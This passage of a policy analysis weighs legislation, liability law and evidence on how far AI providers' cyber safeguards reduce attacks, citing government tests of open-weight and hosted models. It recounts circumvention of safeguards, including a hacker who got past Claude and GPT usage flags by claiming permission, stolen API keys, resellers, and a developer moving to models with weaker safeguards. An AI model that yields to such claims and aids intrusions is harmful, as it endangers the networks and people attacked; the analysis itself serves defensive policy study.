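The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would require incident reports and impose civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, by which time developers may have replaced today's models several times.

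The proposals also differ on whom to trust with testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on an earlier federal blueprint, suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers. It also warns that a testing requirement will have little effect if the agency lacks the staff to keep up with new models.

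None of the three would override stronger state laws, though earlier drafts would have. The Great American AI Act, from which the first FRONTIER Act came, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Representative Scott Peters praised the July version of FRONTIER for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). An override would have given developers a single set of rules, but states would have lost the power to fill gaps in them.

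All three concentrate on whether a model is safe to release. Cyber misuse also depends on what the provider does later, such as when it changes a classifier's threshold, approves a user for verified access or fails to notice a stolen key. A test before release can examine the safeguards in place at the time, but regulators would need continuing access to check them afterwards.

### Identifying customers as banks do

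Some researchers want to make customer identification a legal duty for computing companies. Ansari traces the idea to Egan and Heim, who argued that the US government should require companies that rent out computing power to identify customers who train advanced AI. Heim and other colleagues later proposed that these companies also secure the systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would require US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs that could aid malicious hacking.

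Extending this from training to everyday use is harder. Few companies train large models, and those that do are identifiable and run long jobs. A hosted model receives enormous numbers of small requests, many from programs, and one account may serve thousands of people. A rule would have to specify whether the developer, the cloud host or the deployer checks each of these people.

The cost of a rule requiring identity checks depends on how many people it covers. Suppose a provider has 100 million users and each check costs $1. Checking everyone would cost $100 million, while checking only the riskiest 1% would cost $1 million. These figures are invented, but they show why providers now reserve identity checks for verified access and suspicious accounts. A selective rule would miss attackers whose use looks ordinary.

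The privacy objection applies even if identity checks are cheap. A database that links people's identity documents to everything they have asked an AI would attract thieves, and some honest people, such as journalists and dissidents, have good reasons to stay anonymous. Banks in the United States must not only identify their customers but also report suspicious transactions to the government. An equivalent rule for AI would require providers to report suspicious conversations, including innocent ones that classifiers flag by mistake.

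Strict checks may also push misuse elsewhere instead of preventing it. Alexander and Gomes, cited by Ansari, argue that capable open-weight models let people bypass controls on a few large cloud companies. Unauthorised resellers offer another way around the checks, and an attacker needs only one source that has none. Honest users who lack the right documents, meanwhile, may lose access to the hosted model altogether.

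These objections are much weaker against a rule that covers only the riskiest uses. Someone who wants a model to write exploits gives up little privacy by proving they work for a security firm, and open-weight models are a poorer substitute for the hardest tasks. Such a rule would mostly require every provider to do what Anthropic and OpenAI already do. It would not stop an attacker who uses a verified customer's stolen key.

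### Could a victim sue the provider?

A victim who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that the failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. Each is hard to prove in a case about AI-aided hacking.

American courts usually don't require people to control strangers, so a victim would have to argue that the developer itself created the risk by offering a tool that can break into networks. The developer could answer that it also offers the same customers word processing and debugging.

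To decide whether a company took reasonable care, courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose better monitoring would cost $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $500 million attack from 2% to 1%. It would prevent an expected loss of $5 million a year, so leaving it out would be negligent. But if the monitoring also interrupted honest work worth $4 million a year, and a court counted that loss, the burden would be $6 million and leaving it out would no longer be negligent. These figures are again invented, and a real court would have trouble estimating any of them.

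Foreseeability is easier for the victim to prove. Developers publish reports on attackers who misuse their models, and OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity before releasing it. Developers could hardly argue that hacking was unforeseeable, though they might argue that nobody could have predicted the particular attack.

The company's natural defence is that a criminal chose to commit the crime, since a deliberate criminal act can relieve a careless company of liability to the victim. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, this defence fails if the risk of that act is what made the company's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves a broken lock on the front door can't always blame the burglar. Safeguards against hacking exist because people will try to hack, so this exception could defeat the company's defence if the victim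 first establishes that the company owed them a duty of care.

The company may have a stronger defense on causation. If the attacker could have done the same thing with an open-weight model or ordinary hacking tools, the missing safeguard made no difference. This comparison resembles the capability-gain score for jailbreaks, and the defense would be strongest for a company whose model was no better at hacking than freely available ones.

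Courts also often refuse compensation in negligence cases for purely financial losses, which are the main harm from many intrusions. A hospital patient physically injured because an attack disabled equipment would have a better claim than a company that lost sales.

Other theories of liability also face obstacles. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by giving the attackers' group the same services as everyone else. A provider that knowingly kept serving an identified attacker would have a weaker defense. Companies might also invoke Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for other people's content. Courts have not settled whether it covers text that a company's own model generates.

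A claim against a deployer or a customer may depend on whether they had been warned. A deployer that received a specific complaint about one user and left the account open has a weaker defense than one that never knew. The nearest precedent for a customer who exposes an API key may be the cases about drivers who leave their keys in the car. American courts have disagreed about whether such a driver is liable if a thief takes the car and injures someone.

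### Whether strong safeguards should reduce liability

Under negligence law, strong safeguards already help a defendant, because a company that took reasonable care is not liable for the harm that remains. Some proposals would go further by creating a safe harbour, which would protect any company that meets a published standard. Developers would have a clear reason to invest in safeguards, and smaller deployers would know what they have to do. But victims would go without compensation whenever a compliant safeguard failed, and an outdated standard could protect companies that ignore new attacks.

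The blueprint calls for liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour. The Institute for Security and Technology considers this the part that would give the other duties consequences, but says the blueprint states it only as a principle and that turning it into a standard will be difficult. A Senate draft in September proposed a duty of care for AI companies and an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

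The SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That description fits the attack on Hugging Face, but it fits cyber misuse poorly, because a criminal who directs an agent to break into a network intends the break-in.

Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, would give developers the strongest reason to prevent harm. They could also spread the cost across their customers, which no single victim can do. But the cost would fall on providers of hosted models, who are easy to identify, and this could push customers towards open-weight models.

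Liability can also discourage monitoring. A victim's lawyer can use a flag that nobody followed up as evidence, so a company might prefer to keep fewer records. Courts or legislators could counter this by treating a failure to monitor as a breach in itself, though that would put more pressure on companies to store customers' conversations.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will extend strict liability to some software, including AI products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A company can't reduce what it owes merely because a third party contributed to the damage, but the victim must still show that the product was defective. Only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes damage to property used solely for work, so it would do little for the businesses and government agencies that attackers usually target. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI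 liability in 2025.

### What courts have decided

No court appears to have decided in a published judgment whether a developer, cloud host or deployer is liable for a cyberattack carried out with help from a hosted model. Arguments about negligence are therefore predictions based on cases about other products.

Courts have acted against some people who misuse models. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court gave a man a suspended prison sentence for creating malware with the help of AI chatbots. The case did not address whether the chatbot companies were responsible. The court orders Microsoft obtained against Storm-2139 likewise concerned the people who sold and used stolen access.

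A victim who wants to bring the first case against a provider may have trouble getting evidence. The best record of what the model contributed is the attacker's conversation with it. Anthropic normally deletes that conversation after 30 days, and many victims discover an intrusion later than that.

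## How far the safeguards reduce attacks

It is hard to measure how far the safeguards reduce attacks, because that requires estimating how many attacks would have happened without them. Providers count the requests they block and the accounts they ban, and government agencies hear about some of the attacks that succeed, but neither can see how many attackers gave up and how many switched to another tool. A victim who sues a provider faces the same difficulty, because they have to show that a missing safeguard made a difference.

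### What would count as success

Safeguards could reduce the number of attacks, make attacks less effective, make them take more money or effort, or give defenders more time. They can achieve one of these without the others. For example, a hacker who loses access to Claude and carries on with a weaker model is still attacking people, but may do less damage.

| Goal | What researchers have measured | What is missing |
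|---|---|---|
| Fewer attacks | Blocks, bans and reported incidents | How many attacks there would have been without safeguards |
| Weaker attacks | What a model can do with its safeguards on and off | What attackers achieve with whatever they use instead |
| Higher costs | The price of running models, and of jailbreaking a few of them | The time and labour attackers spend |
| More time | How many months open-weight models trail hosted ones | How much defenders repair in those months |

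The best measurements are of time. Nobody appears to have measured a fall in the number of attacks.

The effect of higher costs depends on how an attacker works. Zhuo and colleagues describe one who uses agents to try thousands of targets and can afford to fail at most of them. Let *p* be the chance of success against one target, *V* the value of a success and *c* the cost of running the model for one target. Let *J* be the cost of getting past the safeguards, and *N* the number of targets the attacker reaches before the provider closes that route. The attack pays if:

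*pV* > *c* + *J* ÷ *N*

Suppose an attacker spends $10 per target to run the model, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and earns $50,000, an average of $50 per target. A $300 jailbreak that works for 1,000 targets adds only 30 cents to the cost of each. If the provider blocks it after five targets, the jailbreak adds $60 per target, and the attacker loses money on average. These figures are invented, but they suggest that detecting misuse quickly deters this kind of attacker more than making jailbreaks moderately expensive.

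### Zhipu gives up on Fable

Some of the clearest evidence that a safeguard changed someone's behaviour comes from a company that was copying models rather than breaking into networks. Before releasing GLM 5.3, the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from leading American models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's researchers turned public lists of software flaws into practice challenges so they could train their own model on the answers.

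Zhipu tried Claude Fable first, but Fable's cyber safeguards made its answers less useful, and Zhipu eventually gave up on it. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, specifically because they judged these to have weaker safeguards. The other company's model solved the challenges, and Opus 4.6 mainly graded the solutions.

A fall in traffic could have many causes, but Anthropic gives the employees' own reason for leaving. It does not explain how it learned this, and it has an interest in showing that its newest safeguards work. Zhipu also needed many good answers, whereas an intruder may need only a few, so safeguards that work against Zhipu may not stop an intruder.

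The safeguards protected Fable, but Zhipu continued its project elsewhere, partly on an older model from the same developer. Anthropic does not say whether GLM 5.3 ended up worse at hacking as a result. Its research also found that copying a leading model's general reasoning can make another model better at dangerous cyber tasks, even when few of the copied answers concern hacking. A developer that blocks questions about exploits may therefore still pass on some of the underlying ability.

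### Where blocked attackers go

Criminologists call this kind of move displacement. Let *b* be the share of attacks that a provider blocks, *s* the share of blocked attackers who switch to a substitute, and *q* how effective the substitute is compared with the original. The total harm then falls by:

*b*(1 − *sq*)

If the provider blocks 90% of attacks and two-thirds of the blocked attackers switch to a model that is half as effective, harm falls by 60%. If the substitute is just as good, harm falls by only 30%. The provider would record the same 90% block rate in both cases.

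Police operations against criminal software offer a rough comparison. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes Operation Endgame, an international campaign that has shut down several malware services since 2024. Three of them reappeared within three, five and six months. Some criminals moved to a rival service, which the police later shut down too. But the security company Proofpoint, which Uren cites, noted that the criminals had to spend time and effort rebuilding their attacks each time.

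Switching AI models is probably easier, because attack software can often send the same requests to a different model. It can also be cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, compares costs using July prices. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and an attacker who rents private computers may pay more. The models also got different distances through the attack, but on tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 still cost less than half as much.

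Attackers therefore have little financial reason to put up with a hosted model's safeguards. They keep using the model mainly if it is better or easier to use, or if someone else is paying for it.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Attacks that use AI became more common in the autumn, while providers were tightening their safeguards. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, as Martin recorded. Organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks with agent software that security testers had designed. The NCSC said such attacks were getting cheaper largely because this software was easy to get and to combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

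Resellers connect part of this rise to hosted models, but the NCSC did not say how large a part, and Martin's article does not give the number of incidents. The statement also does not establish how many of these attacks would have happened anyway. If existing criminals add an AI agent to their usual work, AI-assisted attacks increase even if total attacks do not.

British officials had been more cautious earlier in the autumn. In September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) noted that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Experts still had not seen one by 3 November, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026). The statements may describe different things, since a rise in AI-assisted attacks need not match the rise in newly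 discovered flaws. Victims also take time to notice and report a break-in, so a rise that began in September might not have been visible until November.

The FBI followed with a public warning on 5 December. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI did not name the attackers or the American agencies they targeted. In the same week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

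The FBI's warning is mainly about ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing that criminals began to abuse within weeks of its release in July. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of a report by The Hacker News, adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. The code-sharing site GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October. By late November, a count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet had reached 8,427, about 90% of which had first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so not every panel represents an attacker. The growth after the removal still shows that a takedown achieves little once people have copies, which is also true of open-weight models.

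A tool like ARTEX directs an attack but needs a model to make the decisions. Neither Skinner's article nor ThreatRoundup's summary identifies the models behind these campaigns, so the attackers might have got past a hosted model's safeguards, or used a model that had none.

The NCSC's description of the attacks suggests that the strictest safeguards had little bearing on many of them. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. Providers mainly block exploit writing and searches for flaws that only experts could find. An agent needs much less skill to look for forgotten keys and unpatched servers.

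### How far open-weight models trail

The value of restricting a hosted model depends heavily on what attackers can download instead. Government testers measured this several times in 2026.

| Test | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| 70 short cyber tasks, July | GLM-5.2, released in June | Similar to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier |
| The Last Ones, a weakly defended simulated network, July | GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier |
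| The Last Ones, July | Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average | The best US models reached step 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, July | Kimi K3 gained full control in none of 41 tasks | The best US models did so in 20 on average |
| Doing Life, a newer simulated network, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro finished 3 of 10 attempts | Claude Mythos 5 finished 2 of 10 |

AISI used the first two rows to estimate that open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It trusts the short tasks more than the simulated networks, of which it had only a few. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

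Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, ran these tests jointly with AISI. The gap seems much larger here because the comparison was with the best hosted models of the day, after the large advances of the spring. An open model can match the hosted models of six months earlier and still be far behind the current ones.

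In July AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat those advances, but by December one had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports similar results for the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than earlier ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, but only to trusted partners. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so anyone could download a comparable model about five months after Mythos 5's release. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held.

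One model succeeded in three of ten attempts and the other in two of ten, which is too little data to rank them but supports the claim that they are comparable. The networks had no human defenders, so the results do not show that Kimi could get into a well-defended company. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42. Kimi refused none of AISI's cyber tasks, so the testers did not need to jailbreak or modify it, and an attacker would not need to either.

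Hosted models still lead on the hardest test, the Zero Energy network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it, but Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did not. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so if the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. The NCSC also expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best hosted models in 2027.

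### What the delay is worth

AISI calls the gap preparation time, during which defenders can use the best hosted models before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. Its value depends on how fast defenders make repairs. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every *h* months, the share still open after a gap of *G* months is:

2^(−*G*/*h*)

| Gap | Still open if half are fixed every 2 months | Still open if half are fixed every 6 months |
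|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 63% |
| 7 months | 9% | 45% |
| 10 months | 3% | 31% |

This example uses two invented repair rates. At the faster rate, defenders fix three-quarters of the flaws in the four months before attackers get a comparable model. At the slower rate, most of the flaws are still open after four months, and almost a third would remain after ten. An organisation that never installs updates gains nothing from any delay.

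Software makers have been using the time to fix flaws. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project behind Linux, the operating system many servers run on, had patched more than a thousand in a month. But a patch protects only the customers who install it. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates throughout their systems. A published patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, which leaves customers who are slow to install it worse off than before.

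The gap also doesn't protect against attackers who can already misuse a hosted model with a stolen key or a working jailbreak, because they don't have to wait for an open-weight version.

### Attackers that providers don't find

Providers choose which cases to publish and can't report misuse they failed to detect. The number of banned accounts can rise because there are more attackers or because detection has improved, and it can fall because attackers have left or learned to hide.

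Uren describes a case in which OALABS Research, a security research group, obtained a hacker's working files from a computer he had been using to launch attacks. The hacker had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He was careless, editing his CV on the same machine, and many of his instructions to the models were vague. Across more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He got past these by insisting that he had permission.

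The providers may have noticed more than the flags in his files show, since the files would not record monitoring done after a request. Both models also came out before Anthropic and OpenAI introduced stricter safeguards in 2026. But the case is better evidence about missed attacks than a provider's own report, because OALABS did not depend on a provider having caught him.

Many such cases could yield an estimate of how often a provider detects attackers. If incident responders identified 50 attackers who had used a particular model, and the provider had already banned 20 of them, its detection rate for that kind of attacker would be about 40%. The rate would not apply to all misuse, because responders mostly see attackers who succeeded, but it would be more informative than a count of bans.

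### Few studies compare attackers with and without AI

OALABS thought that Claude supplied much of the skill the hacker lacked, but a single case can't show what he would have managed without it. A controlled trial could measure the model's effect by randomly assigning people with similar skills to use ordinary tools, a model with its safeguards on, or the same model with them off. Comparing the group without safeguards to the group with ordinary tools would show the model's uplift, and comparing it to the group with safeguards would show how much of that uplift the safeguards remove.

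*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a simpler comparison that Meta ran in 2024. Sixty-two volunteers, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet and then a similar one with help from Llama 3. The model made no significant difference for either the experts or the novices. This result is too old to apply to models that can complete an attack by themselves. The trial also did not test safeguards, because no group used a more restricted model.

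The evidence from 2026 consists mostly of case studies and tests of models working alone. AISI and CAISI tested the American models in the July comparison with their system-level safeguards off, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Anthropic judges uplift in its case studies by how much faster, wider or deeper an attack became with AI, but it has to estimate what the same attacker would have done without it. A trial with current models and realistic substitutes, including open-weight models, would fill the largest gap.

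### The case for tight restriction

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, giving it only to selected defenders. The case for such restrictions is strongest if attackers benefit from a new model sooner than defenders do. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, believes they do, at least in the short term, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. A hospital's defensive agent may shut down the hospital's own systems by mistake, whereas an attacker whose agent makes a mistake may lose one target among thousands. The FBI's advice reflects the same concern. It wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically but keep a person's approval for payments, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026).

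AISI adds that publishing a dangerous model's weights is irreversible. But a provider whose safeguards are too strict can loosen them later, as Anthropic did with Fable's biology blocks. This difference is a reason to start with restricted access when nobody knows how harmful a model will be. AISI does not conclude that all models should stay closed, because open models let organisations keep their data private, adapt the model, and rely on a version that no provider can change or discontinue.

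Uren replies that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". Writing in June, he urged governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Moonshot published the weights of a comparable model five months later, so he was right to expect that the restriction wouldn't last long, though few people own a computer that could run Moonshot's model. But even a short delay can be useful, and defenders had those five months to use Mythos to find and repair flaws.

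### The case for broad access

Uren would put less effort into mandatory guardrails and export bans and more into securing government and private systems. He argues that ordinary hacking no longer needs the best models, and that a provider cannot tell legitimate testing from crime without knowing the user's intent. The NCSC's experience supports him on basic security, as it believes established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Good maintenance also protects a system whether the attacker uses Claude, a stolen key or an open-weight model.

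Zhuo and colleagues make a different argument, that defenders need offensive AI to predict how attacks will happen at scale. Cheap agents make it profitable to attack small and obscure systems that criminals used to ignore, and there are too few human experts to test them all. Bianco's complaint that safeguards slow down incident responders lends some support to this argument.

Supporters of restriction can answer that securing those systems takes years. Uren himself calls it "a heavy lift", and the organisations with the weakest security are often the least able to improve it quickly. They benefit most from delay, provided someone helps them use the time to improve their security. Verified access also meets part of the demand for offensive tools without giving them to everyone.

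Zhuo and colleagues would accept some of this. Their plan for audited test networks is closer to Anthropic's tiers than to unrestricted access, because it would release more widely only purely defensive agents built from what the offensive ones learn. They disagree with Anthropic mainly about how long restrictions can stay effective.
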